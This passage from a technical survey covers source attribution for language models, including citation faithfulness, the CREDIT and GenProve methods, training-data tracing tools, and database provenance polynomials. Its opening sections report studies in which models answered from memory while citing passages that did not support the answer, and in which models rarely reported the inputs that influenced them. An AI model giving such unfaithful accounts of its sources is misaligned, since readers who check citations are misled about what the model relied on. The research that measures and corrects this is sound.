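Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2 and 15.7% of the tested answers came from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100% of these answers still included a citation, about the same rate as for answers taken from the passages. These citations were incorrect as well as unfaithful, because the passages no longer contained the original number. With unedited passages, the same behavior would produce correct citations, and checking whether the cited passage supports the answer would not reveal that the model had answered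 from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also report that language models trained to judge whether one text implies another could not tell the two kinds of answer apart. Their explanation, that a post-rationalized citation supports its statement, does not fit their own test, in which the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory. An accurate checker should have detected the contradiction, so the failure shows a weakness of these particular checkers.

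Like planting, this edit changes the situation it is meant to measure. A model that would normally read a date from a passage may ignore an implausible one and answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The rates therefore partly reflect how readily a model ignores evidence that contradicts its memory.

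The experiment also shows that a model may use the passages it is given even when it can answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but for 191 of those it gave the number in the edited passages instead. A model's ability to answer without the passages is therefore not enough to show that its citation is post-rationalized.

### Training models to report what they relied on

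Researchers can also use removal tests to train models to report their sources more accurately. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ask a model to end each answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and names the information it depended on, or "none". Their training method, CREDIT, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question that comes with a piece of information pointing to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage.
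2. The model answers the question four more times without that information.
3. The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model did not give the suggested answer, or gave it at least three times in four without the information. The method discards the cases in between.
4. A program rewrites only the last line to match this label, and the model trains on the result.

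For an influential piece, the new line includes the source's name and a statement that the model would not have given this answer without it. The model thus learns to report what database researchers call counterfactual causes.

Models that haven't been trained to name the information that influenced their answers do it badly. Zhou and colleagues measure this with balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model names influential information and how often it leaves out non-influential information. Guessing gives 0.50. On 1,708 questions that included a user's suggestion, eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, naming 55% of the influential suggestions but also 23% of the non-influential ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named only 10% of the influential suggestions, and GPT-6.1 Sol named 17%.

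On a smaller test set, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and four open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Part of the task is easy, because a model that gives a suggested wrong answer has usually been influenced by the suggestion. Among only the answers that agreed with the suggestion, where agreement can't be used to detect influence, Qwen3-8B still improved from 0.49 to 0.77. A model trained instead to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer, so the training did not help people reading the answer.

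The ability transferred only partly to other kinds of information. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.64 to 0.75 when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information. It barely improved on notes in the system prompt, where a developer gives the model instructions before the user's message. A version trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting other sources, such as search results.

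The labels come from removing one piece of information at a time, so they have the same problem with redundancy as other deletion tests. The method would label both the handbook and the newsletter non-influential and train the model to write "RELIED ON: none". Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with several pieces of information only where the pieces conflicted. Labels based on contingency sets would handle agreeing sources correctly but would require more runs.

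Zhou and colleagues also caution that "non-influential" means only that no change in the answer was measured, and the model may still have used the information internally. The trained line is best understood as a prediction of what a removal test would find. It saves the extra runs but does not record how the model produced the answer.

### Detailed links that measure support

Other systems give more detailed citations without testing use at all. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, train a model to attach links to each sentence of its answer while writing it. Each link identifies a document, a sentence in it and one of three relations:

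- **Quotation:** the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source sentence.
- **Compression:** the answer summarizes information from one or more source sentences.
- **Inference:** the answer draws a conclusion from one or more source sentences.

The training data consist of questions, documents and answers, with links that GPT-4o proposed and human experts checked. Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for answers similar to the reference answers and for links that matched the reference links.

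GenProve scored 51.2 on a scale where 100 means all links match the reference exactly, including the relation. The best of 14 other models, GLM-4.5, scored 44.6, and GPT-5 scored 17.9. All the models scored higher on quotation than on compression or inference. When only the document had to match, GenProve scored 92.4, so most of its errors concern the exact sentence or the relation.

These scores measure support, since the experts checked whether the source sentences back the reference answer and could not know which sentences GenProve would use. Wei and colleagues did not remove or change a source to see whether the answer changed. A model that answered from memory and then chose the expected sentences would receive full marks for its links. Better links also do not guarantee better answers. When Wei and colleagues dropped the reward for similar answers in one variant of the training, the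 link score rose to 60.3 but the quality of the answers fell sharply.

Exact matching can also mark good citations as wrong if the same fact appears elsewhere. In a benchmark that scores citations against a fixed list, Yuan and colleagues found that 11.4% of the citations marked wrong pointed to a full copy of a required fact.

GenProve's links also lack the structure of why-provenance, because all the links for a sentence form a single set, as in lineage. If an answer sentence has two inference links, the format does not indicate whether the conclusion needs both source sentences or follows from either one. So a reader who finds an error in one source cannot tell from the links whether the conclusion is still supported.

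More detailed links do not necessarily change what readers do, either. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that matches the claims in a model's answer with claims and evidence in scientific papers and marks those without support. In a study with 26 researchers, participants trusted the model less with this interface than with ordinary source citations, but they relied on the model's text just as much when editing.

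## Finding the training document behind a sentence

Citations usually point to documents in the context or to ones that a search found afterwards. When a model answers from its training data, the source is somewhere among billions of documents that the reader never sees. Where-provenance, which traces a value to the cells that a query copied it from, would be ideal here. A database can provide it because copying is an operation in the query that the system can log. Training only adjusts shared parameters, so there is no copy operation to log.

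Anyone who has the training data can still search it for the model's exact words, or for a document that states the same fact.

### Exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

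Reading all of this for every answer would take far too long, so the system prepares an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted like a dictionary by the text that begins there, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To find the longest match that starts at a given token of the answer, the system looks up everything from that token to the end of the answer. This text rarely occurs in full, but the lookup finds where it would belong in the sorted list, and one of the two neighboring entries shares the longest opening with it. The system runs these lookups in parallel, one for each token, and then takes five steps:

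1. It keeps matches that stay within one sentence and are not part of a longer match.
2. From these, it selects the ones whose tokens are least common overall, which favors long matches with rare words. The number it selects is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches into one highlighted passage.
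5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

For answers of 458 tokens on average, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

The merging step can mislead readers by highlighting a sentence that no training document contains. Suppose the training data contain the sentences "The Blue team's office is in Oslo" and "The Red team's canteen is in Bergen", and a model writes "The Red team's office is in Oslo". The longest matches are "The Red team's" and "team's office is in Oslo". They share the word "team's", so if the system selects both, it merges them and highlights the whole sentence.

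Liu, Blanton and colleagues offer the system as a way to explore where a model may have learned a phrase. They warn against reading the documents it finds as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated only 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the question and answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model solves a competition problem, and one line of its working calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The system finds that line in the training data, but a model that can do the calculation would write the same line without copying it.

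Exact matching also misses sources whose wording differs slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches more than a trillion tokens for similar phrases as well as identical ones.

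### Why a match does not prove copying

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must have trained on an exact copy of a text to reproduce it. They gave a model the first 25 tokens of each training document and collected the cases in which it wrote the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

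Some sequences had near-duplicates or shorter overlaps in the remaining data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. Deleting partial matches as well lowered the share to about 1%. Many memorized texts are boilerplate, and software licenses were prominent among them when *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with an OLMo model.

For the 40%, an exact search of the original data would have found a copy that was not necessary for the model to produce the text. That copy may still have contributed, just as the handbook may have contributed when the newsletter contained the same fact. A search of the filtered data would have found no complete copy, even though the model wrote the text in full. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on many short pieces of a text, and the models learned to reproduce a long sequence that no training example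 contained, so the sequence did not come from any single document.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* describes a method for models whose training data are secret. The method selects likely training texts from a set of candidates while limiting the expected share of false identifications. It does not determine whether a particular answer came from any of those texts.

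### Documents that state the fact

If the wording of an answer is an unreliable guide to its source, one can look for a document that supports its content. Such a search is hard to test on real facts, because a real fact may appear in any number of training documents. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) therefore uses invented facts. Its benchmark, FakeWiki, consists of 3,537 encyclopedia articles that language models wrote about people, places and things that do not exist. The researchers further trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles, then asked them questions that had not appeared in training. The models could only have learned the answers from these articles, so the source of each answer is known.

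They also made the search harder. For each article, they wrote paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which keep the topic and much of the wording but lack the facts needed for the answer. They disguised the questions too, for example by posing them as part of a role-play.

Li and colleagues compared three approaches:

- Eleven baselines search by shared words or by similarity in meaning.
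- SteerFuse adds a signal from the model's activations to a search by meaning. It estimates whether reading a document would push the model toward the answer.
- ScoringModel is a small network trained on answers whose source article is known, with anti-documents among the wrong choices.

The table gives the percentage of answers for which a correct source was among the top ten results, averaged over the nine models:

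| Question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| In a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Amid unrelated text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

MinHash, which measures the overlap in wording between two texts, found a correct source for at most 0.5% of the answers, because a short answer shares few phrases with a whole article. ScoringModel did best, but it needs training examples with known sources, which nobody has for ordinary training data.

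These methods rank documents by how well they support an answer, and Li and colleagues caution that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer. Using invented facts makes support better evidence that the model used a document, because a model that has learned such a fact must have learned it from some version of the right article. But the benchmark accepts any version, so a correct result does not show whether the model relied on the original or a paraphrase.

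### Influential passages that do not state the fact

With real facts, the documents that support an answer can differ from those the model used to produce it, even among the best-ranked documents. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* with TrackStar, which estimates a passage's influence by comparing its gradient with the answer's. They applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data, which required an index of 87 terabytes.

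In a controlled test, BM25 and TrackStar each searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of 5,415 facts. BM25 placed a sentence that states the fact among its top ten results for 77% of the facts, and TrackStar for 50%. The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's sentences raised that probability by 0.90 percentage points on average, BM25's by 0.41, and the sentences known to state the fact by only 0.52.

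Many influential passages supported a guess at the fact without stating it. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The name may help the model guess a city in Ethiopia. However, the extra training step measures what a passage would add to the finished model, not what it contributed during training, so a passage that taught the model a fact early on may add little.

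TrackStar's results came closer to the sentences that state the fact as models grew and trained for longer. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier tests favored methods like BM25 because questions and sources shared so many words. When they paraphrased the data to remove this overlap, methods that estimate influence outperformed BM25.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need the sentences that state a fact. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified facts it had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then deleted every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, along with sentences that mentioned only one if that name was not very common, and trained a new model. Of the roughly 660 well-documented facts that the first model had learned, the new one still got about 400 right.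 Some of those answers may have been good guesses, since the model chose from a list of possible answers, and the filter may have missed some sentences.

The other 261 facts did depend on the deleted sentences as a group. But of the ten sentences that an influence method ranked highest for each of these facts, only 19% contained both names, and 66% contained just one. Not all of the sentences with one name are errors, because the researchers had also deleted some sentences of that kind.

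### A thousand pages with the same fact

Many facts appear in far more documents than anyone could read. Suppose a thousand pages state that the Red team's office is in Oslo. A database can represent these statements as a table with one tuple per page, containing the page's address, the team and the city. Without the address, the tuples would be identical and the table would contain only one of them.

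If a query asks for the city of the Red team's office, any page is enough. Learning usually takes more repetition. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, tested only facts whose two names occur together at least ten times, because they did not expect a model to learn from less. A query that requires ten pages to agree imitates this:

| Notion | One page is enough | Ten pages are needed |
|---|---|---|
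| Lineage | all 1,000 tuples | all 1,000 tuples |
| Minimal witnesses | 1,000 sets of one tuple | about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten tuples |
| Where-provenance of "Oslo" | 1,000 city cells | 1,000 city cells |
| Deletion effect of each tuple | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility of each tuple | 1/1,000 | 1/991 |
| Shapley value of each tuple | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

None of these notions singles out one page as the source, because the pages play identical roles. A search still has to put some pages first. OLMoTrace would show ten pages picked at random from those that contain the model's exact words. BM25 would rank first the pages that share the most words with the question and answer, even though other pages state the fact just as clearly.

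The way researchers score a search also determines which notion of provenance they are testing. DataDignity's measure requires only one correct version, which resembles finding a single witness. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for every correct version, which is closer to lineage. They trained a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied the number of differently worded documents per fact. If a fact has N documents, the score is the share of them that appear in the top N results.

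TRAK, which estimates influence from gradients, scored about 0.9 with one document per fact and below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC, which approximates the same kind of influence differently, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25 still scored well because the functions had distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues trace these failures to how the methods score a document. Only a few of a document's tokens carry the fact, but the methods average over every token. The usual loss also shrinks the gradient for a token by a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At p = 0.99, only 1% remains, so the tokens the model has learned best contribute least to the score. Repetition probably makes this worse by making the model more certain. When the researchers removed this factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the average score rose by 35 to 72 percentage points,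 depending on the method.

They also tested the first of these changes on another dataset by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. Accuracy on the affected facts fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the corrected one. This is evidence that the model used the deleted documents as a group, but not that it used any particular one.

A search may not be worth the effort for very common facts. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that newsworthy claims need attribution but a statement like "grass is green" does not.

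### Networks that name a training example

Another approach is to build the link to the training data into the model. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025), in *Provenance Networks*, number the training examples and train a network to output the number of each example it is given. For a new input, the network outputs the number of a similar training example. They tested this on images, not on language models.

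In the simplest version, the network outputs only this number, and a program looks up the label of that training image. The label then has exact where-provenance, since the program copies it from one known record. The choice of record still depends on parameters that all the training images shaped. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this version identified every training image correctly but recognized only 84.6% of new digits. When half of the training targets pointed to a different image of the same digit, it recognized 98.8% of new digits but identified the exact training image only about half the time.

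A version with two outputs, one for the label and one for the example, reached about 99% on both tasks. But it doesn't look up the label in the example it names, so that example is a similar case and not necessarily a cause of the label.

The output layer needs a separate set of parameters for every training example. In the simplest version, this layer has 123 million of the network's 129 million parameters, for 60,000 images. With as many parameters per document, a layer for the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would have about 6.5 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Kayyam and colleagues made the layer smaller by training on a selection of the images, and 30% of MNIST was enough for 98.9% accuracy. The network did not learn from the remaining images, so a language model trained this way would not learn from most of its training data.

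## Provenance polynomials

A network that names a training example has to learn the link between its output and that example. A database can trace its output without learning, by carrying a label for each tuple through every operator of a query. Lineage and why-provenance do this but lose information, such as whether a query used a tuple once or twice. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced labels that keep this information and can be used to compute both lineage and why-provenance.

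"Provenance Semirings" starts from four calculations that other researchers had developed separately: counting duplicate tuples, attaching conditions to tuples that may be missing, attaching random events to tuples, and tracking lineage. All four follow the same pattern.

### From tables to a polynomial

Each stored tuple gets its own symbol, and a tuple that is not in the table counts as 0. Every operator then has a rule:

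- A join multiplies the annotations of the rows it combines.
- Projection and union add the annotations of all rows that merge into one.
- Selection multiplies a row's annotation by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it does not.
- Renaming leaves annotations as they are.

For the question "Which cities have staff?", the symbols are the labels r1, r2 and r3 for Ana, Ben and Cai, and s1 and s2 for the offices of the Red and Blue teams. The join gives three rows:

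| Joined row | Annotation |
|---|---|
| (Ana, Red, Oslo) | r1 · s1 |
| (Ben, Red, Oslo) | r2 · s1 |
| (Cai, Blue, Oslo) | r3 · s2 |

The projection onto the city column merges these rows into (Oslo) and adds their annotations, so the provenance polynomial of the answer is

r1s1 + r2s1 + r3s2

Multiplication stands for joint use and addition for alternatives. The polynomial therefore shows three derivations of Oslo, each of which needs two tuples.

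Exponents and coefficients appear in the polynomials of less direct queries. The roundabout query, which pairs each employee with everyone on the same team, gives Ana's row the polynomial r1² + r1r2. In an example from Green and colleagues, an answer with the polynomial 2s² + rs has three derivations. Two use the tuple s twice, and the third uses r and s once each.

### Commutative semirings

The rules use only addition, multiplication, 0 and 1, and these need not be the ordinary ones for numbers. A commutative semiring is any set K with two operations, + and ·, and two different elements, 0 and 1, such that for all a, b and c in K:

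- a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and a + 0 = a
- a · b = b · a, (a · b) · c = a · (b · c), and a · 1 = a
- a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c
- a · 0 = 0

The definition does not require subtraction or division. The natural numbers are a commutative semiring. So are the values true and false, with "or" as addition, "and" as multiplication, false as 0 and true as 1.

These laws correspond to ways a database may rearrange a query. For example, the database could first reduce Staff to its team column and then join it with Teams. The first step gives Red the annotation r1 + r2 and Blue the annotation r3. The result after the join is (r1 + r2) · s1 + r3 · s2, which equals the earlier polynomial because multiplication distributes over addition. Green and colleagues prove that a list of standard rearrangements, such as reordering joins, preserves annotations if and only if K is a commutative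 semiring.

The list leaves out two rules that hold for tables without duplicates. Under these rules, joining or uniting a table with itself gives back the same table. Both rules fail if rows can repeat. For example, uniting a table with itself doubles the number of copies of each row. The simple query and the roundabout query on Staff can therefore have different polynomials, r1 and r1² + r1r2, although they return the same rows.

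### The factorization theorem

Suppose every stored tuple has a value in some commutative semiring K, such as a cost or a number of copies. There are two ways to find the value of an answer. One is to run the query directly on these values, adding and multiplying as K prescribes. The other is to run the query once on symbols and replace the symbols with their values afterwards. The central theorem of Green and colleagues is that both give the same result for every positive query q:

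q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄))

Here R stands for the tables with values from K, and R̄ for the same tables with symbols in place of those values. The function v assigns each symbol its value, and Eval_v computes the value of a polynomial using the operations of K. A coefficient such as the 2 in 2s² stands for repeated addition, so 2s² means s² + s².

The theorem holds because the value of a sum is the sum of its terms' values, and likewise for products. Every operator only adds and multiplies annotations, so replacing symbols with values before or after any single operator gives the same result. The same is therefore true for the whole query.

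Polynomials are the most general annotation for positive queries, because any annotation of an answer in a commutative semiring can be calculated from the answer's polynomial without returning to the tables. They also make no unnecessary distinctions, since any two different polynomials give different numbers of derivations for some choice of duplicate counts.

The Oslo polynomial has at least four useful readings. For the third, suppose that checking a tuple takes 5 minutes for r1, 2 for r2, 1 for r3, 3 for s1 and 6 for s2:

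| Question | Value of each tuple | Addition | Multiplication | Result for Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Oslo an answer? | true | or | and | true |
| How many derivations are there? | 1 | + | × | 3 |
| How long does the quickest check take? | its time in minutes | the smaller value | + | 5 |
| What are the witnesses? | a collection holding only {the tuple} | combine the collections | unite each set in one with each set in the other | {{r1, s1}, {r2, s1}, {r3, s2}} |

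The three derivations take 8, 5 and 7 minutes to check, so the quickest check takes 5 minutes. In this reading, the semiring's 0 represents an infinite time, since nobody can check a missing tuple.

*Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (Grädel and Tannen, 2018) describes another interpretation of the polynomials, for secret data. A derivation requires the highest clearance required by any of its tuples, and an answer requires the lowest clearance required by any of its derivations. If only the Red team's office is secret, the public may still learn that Oslo has staff, because Cai's derivation uses only public tuples.

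If each of the five tuples is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, Oslo has probability 17/32, because 17 of the 32 possible subsets are witnesses. Adding the probabilities of the three derivations, each 1/4, gives 3/4, which is too high because several derivations can hold at once. Two of them also share s1, so they are not independent. One can calculate the correct probability from the polynomial by reading it as a true-or-false condition, but not by substituting probabilities for the tuples and then adding and multiplying. For some queries, no known method calculates this probability quickly on every database.

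A polynomial can also become very long when written out in full. A product of 20 sums with two symbols each has about a million terms. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) extends the PostgreSQL database and avoids this by storing each annotation as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that share intermediate results. In the paper's benchmarks, tracking provenance made queries take about two to three times as long overall.

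### Deleting tuples by setting symbols to zero

Deletion is a special case of the theorem. To find out what happens without s1, one replaces s1 with 0:

r1 · 0 + r2 · 0 + r3s2 = r3s2

Oslo is still an answer, but it now has only one derivation. Setting r3 or s2 to 0 as well makes the polynomial 0, so Oslo is no longer an answer, as the minimal witnesses also showed.

The polynomial gives the outcome for all 32 subsets of the five tuples after a single run of the query. Responsibility and Shapley values depend only on these outcomes, so the polynomial also determines them, although calculating them may still take a long time. By contrast, BLIP and ContextCite must rerun the language model for each subset of the context they test.

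### Recovering lineage and why-provenance

Coarser notions of provenance result from forgetting parts of the polynomial, in steps that Grädel and Tannen (2024), in *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic*, set out. Two answers from the example of Green and colleagues show the effect:

| What remains | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full polynomial | 2s² + rs | 2r² + rs |
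| No coefficients | s² + rs | r² + rs |
| No exponents either (why-provenance) | {{s}, {r, s}} | {{r}, {r, s}} |
| Only sets that contain no other (minimal witnesses) | {{s}} | {{r}} |
| Only the symbols that occur (lineage) | {r, s} | {r, s} |

The lineage is the same for both answers, although only the first survives without r. In their paper, Green and colleagues call lineage "why-provenance".

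Every row of the table belongs to a commutative semiring, so a system that needs only the witnesses can compute them directly, which takes less work than computing the polynomial first. Lineage requires one adjustment because Green and colleagues use the empty set as both 0 and 1. This breaks the law a · 0 = 0 and gives a missing tuple the same label as one that is present but untracked. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with an extra element for missing tuples.

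None of these steps recovers where-provenance. The symbols stand for whole tuples, so the polynomial does not show that the word "Oslo" came from the city column.

### Recursion and aggregation

Some queries refer to their own results. In a table of direct links between places, for example, two places are connected if there is a link between them or if two connections join end to end. If place d has a link to itself with the symbol s, the annotation v of the connection from d to d must satisfy v = s + v². Green and colleagues solve such equations with infinite sums:

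v = s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + …

The term 5s⁴ means that five derivations each use the link four times. The factorization theorem still holds, as long as infinite sums are defined in the semiring.

Totals, averages and maximums cause a more serious problem, because the inputs affect the value in the answer as well as whether the answer exists. Suppose Ana has 2 years of service and Ben has 4, and a query asks for the maximum. The answer is 4, but deleting Ben's tuple changes it to 2. If annotations belong only to whole tuples, the answer tuple (2) needs a polynomial that is false when both input tuples are present and true when only Ana's is. No polynomial can do this, because without subtraction, making another symbol true can never turn a true result false.

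Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, use this argument to show that the original framework cannot handle aggregation. Adding a symbol for absence would help, but a sum would then need a separate row for every possible total, which can mean 2ⁿ rows for n tuples. They instead put annotations inside the value. With Cai's 6 years included, the total is

r1 ⊗ 2 + r2 ⊗ 4 + r3 ⊗ 6

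where ⊗ pairs an annotation with a number. Setting every symbol to 1 gives 12, and setting r2 to 0 gives 8. If Ana's row occurs twice, r1 becomes 2 and the total is 14. The expression has only one term per row.

An average needs two such expressions, one for the sum and one for the count. Both contain r2, so they record Ben's row even though deleting that row leaves the average unchanged.

Aggregation is even harder when a query tests the result. For the Red team, the question "Which teams have more than five years of service in total?" produces the comparison [r1 ⊗ 2 + r2 ⊗ 4 > 5], which is neither true nor false until r1 and r2 have values. Amsterdamer and colleagues therefore keep the whole comparison as a new symbol.

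Sen, Karmakar and colleagues replace the comparison with an ordinary annotation. They go through every combination of present and absent rows, keep those that make the comparison true, and add up their annotations. For the Red team, only the combination with both Ana and Ben qualifies, so the annotation is r1r2. When the comparison requires at least two of the three rows x1, x2 and x3 to be present, the result, read as a true-or-false condition, is x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3.

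The number of combinations doubles with each row, and Sen, Karmakar and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. Common cases, such as testing whether a group has at least a fixed number of rows, are much easier. They ran such queries on 1.6 million objects detected in 239,377 images, looking for images with at least k refrigerators. Tracking provenance took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for every k up to 15. The older approach, which joins the table with itself to find k different objects, was faster up to k = 4 but 106 times slower at k = 15.

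### Negation and difference

A query that removes the rows of one table from another seems to require subtraction. For numbers of copies, subtraction can stop at zero, so 2 minus 5 is 0. The general form of this operation is monus, written a ⊖ b, which is the smallest c for which b + c is at least a. For polynomials, monus works on each coefficient separately.

In the example of the three lists of office requests, let q stand for the Red team's request, f for its refusal and w for the withdrawal of the refusal. For requests without a refusal, the annotation is q ⊖ f. Since q and f are different terms, nothing is subtracted from the coefficient of q, and the result is q. Replacing both symbols with 1 then gives 1, but the query itself gives 1 ⊖ 1 = 0, so the factorization theorem no longer holds. For the full query, the annotation q ⊖ (f ⊖ w) is also q, so it omits the withdrawal, as the lineage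 does.

Monus also breaks a rule about rearranging queries. For ordinary tables, it makes no difference whether one removes the rows of T from S before joining with R or joins first and removes the matching rows afterwards. For polynomials, it can:

- (x + 1) · (x ⊖ 1) = (x + 1) · x = x² + x
- (x + 1) · x ⊖ (x + 1) · 1 = (x² + x) ⊖ (x + 1) = x²

*On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) lists 13 laws that hold for tables with and without duplicates, and proves that for some semirings, including the semiring of security clearances, no definition of difference satisfies them all. The paper wrongly lists polynomials and why-provenance among the semirings in which monus obeys the rule above. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues corrected this with computer-checked proofs, including the calculation with x + 1.

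Allowing negative numbers does not solve the problem either. Subtracting a table R from the empty table should give the empty table, but the result would contain each row of R with a count of −1.

Monus is still useful where these laws are not needed. ProvSQL uses it for difference. *Codd's Theorem for Databases over Semirings* (Badia, Kolaitis and Noguera, 2025) uses it to extend a basic result of database theory, which is that the operators and a logical language can express the same queries.

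Grädel and Tannen avoid subtraction by tracking absent facts as well. Each possible fact has two symbols, p for its presence and p̄ for its absence, with p · p̄ = 0 because a fact cannot be both present and absent. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the query as a logical statement in which "not" applies only to single facts.
2. Replace each fact or missing fact with its symbol.
3. Multiply for "and" and "every", and add for "or" and "some".

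The first step is necessary because, as *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) points out, the provenance of a statement does not determine the provenance of its negation. For example, every false statement has the annotation 0, whatever makes it false, so the annotation does not show why the negation is true.

For the office requests, "requested, and not both refused and not withdrawn" becomes "requested, and either not refused or withdrawn". Its polynomial is

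q · (f̄ + w) = qf̄ + qw

In the actual database the refusal exists, so f̄ is 0 and qw remains. The withdrawal is now part of the explanation, and setting w to 0 correctly removes Red from the answer.

The method also explains why the Green team is an answer to "Which teams have no staff?" If Ana, Ben and Cai are the only possible employees, the annotation is s3 · ā · b̄ · c̄, where s3 is the Green team's tuple and ā stands for the absence of Ana from that team. The method requires a finite list of everyone who could have been on the team.

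A polynomial can also be computed without fixing which facts are true. Grädel and Tannen take three points with five possible arrows between them and test the claim that no point is "dominant", where a dominant point has an arrow to each of the others and none coming back. A single polynomial, with a presence symbol and an absence symbol for each possible arrow, covers all 32 combinations of arrows. Setting the five presence symbols to 0 leaves eight derivations of the claim for the case with no arrows, and setting the five absence symbols to 0 leaves six for the case with all five.

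### What a computation must offer

Provenance polynomials are possible because each query operator is known and has its own rule for combining annotations. The annotation of a joined row depends only on the annotations of the two rows it combines, however those rows were produced. We can therefore compute the provenance of a whole query from the provenance of its parts, just as we compute its answer.

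For the original method to apply, a computation must meet four conditions:

1. Its input consists of separate items that can each carry a symbol.
2. It is built from known operators, and every intermediate result again consists of separate items with annotations.
3. Each operator has a rule that gives the annotation of every output item from the annotations of its input items, using only +, ·, 0 and 1, and the rule is the same for every commutative semiring.
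4. With true and false as annotations, the rules give the same answers as the ordinary computation.

The factorization theorem fails if the third condition is weakened. Amsterdamer and colleagues prove in their work on aggregation that replacing symbols before an operation gives the same result as replacing them after it exactly when the operation has a uniform rule of this kind. The fourth condition ensures that setting a symbol to 0 has the same effect as running the computation without the corresponding item.

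A language model that answers from its context meets the first condition, since each sentence can carry a symbol, but not the second or third. Its intermediate results are arrays of numbers that mix information from many tokens, and its operators include exponentials and divisions, for which a semiring has no rule. Removing a sentence also changes how the model weighs the others, because each token's attention to the text before it is divided into shares that add up to 1, and the remaining shares grow when one disappears. Deleting a sentence's share from the original run is therefore not the same as running the model without that sentence.

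Running the model on chosen parts of its context gives only the true-or-false reading, that is, whether each part leads to the answer. Even for a positive query, this identifies the minimal witnesses but not the polynomial. For example, the simple query and the roundabout query on Staff are equivalent, so no experiment with inputs and outputs can show whether the annotation of Ana's row is r1 or r1² + r1r2.

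## Tracking training examples through gradient descent

A developer who trains a model has the whole training program and all its inputs, so they could label each training example with a symbol and track it through the computation, as database provenance does for tuples in a query. Lineage, the coarsest form of provenance, is easy to work out because after a few updates almost every parameter depends on every example used so far. The lineage of an answer is therefore the whole training set.

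Each update changes nearly all the parameters, and it depends on earlier examples because they shaped the values it starts from. Some parameters change less often. In many models, for example, the numbers that represent a rare word change only in updates whose training text contains that word. But the size of that change depends on all the other parameters, and therefore on every earlier example.

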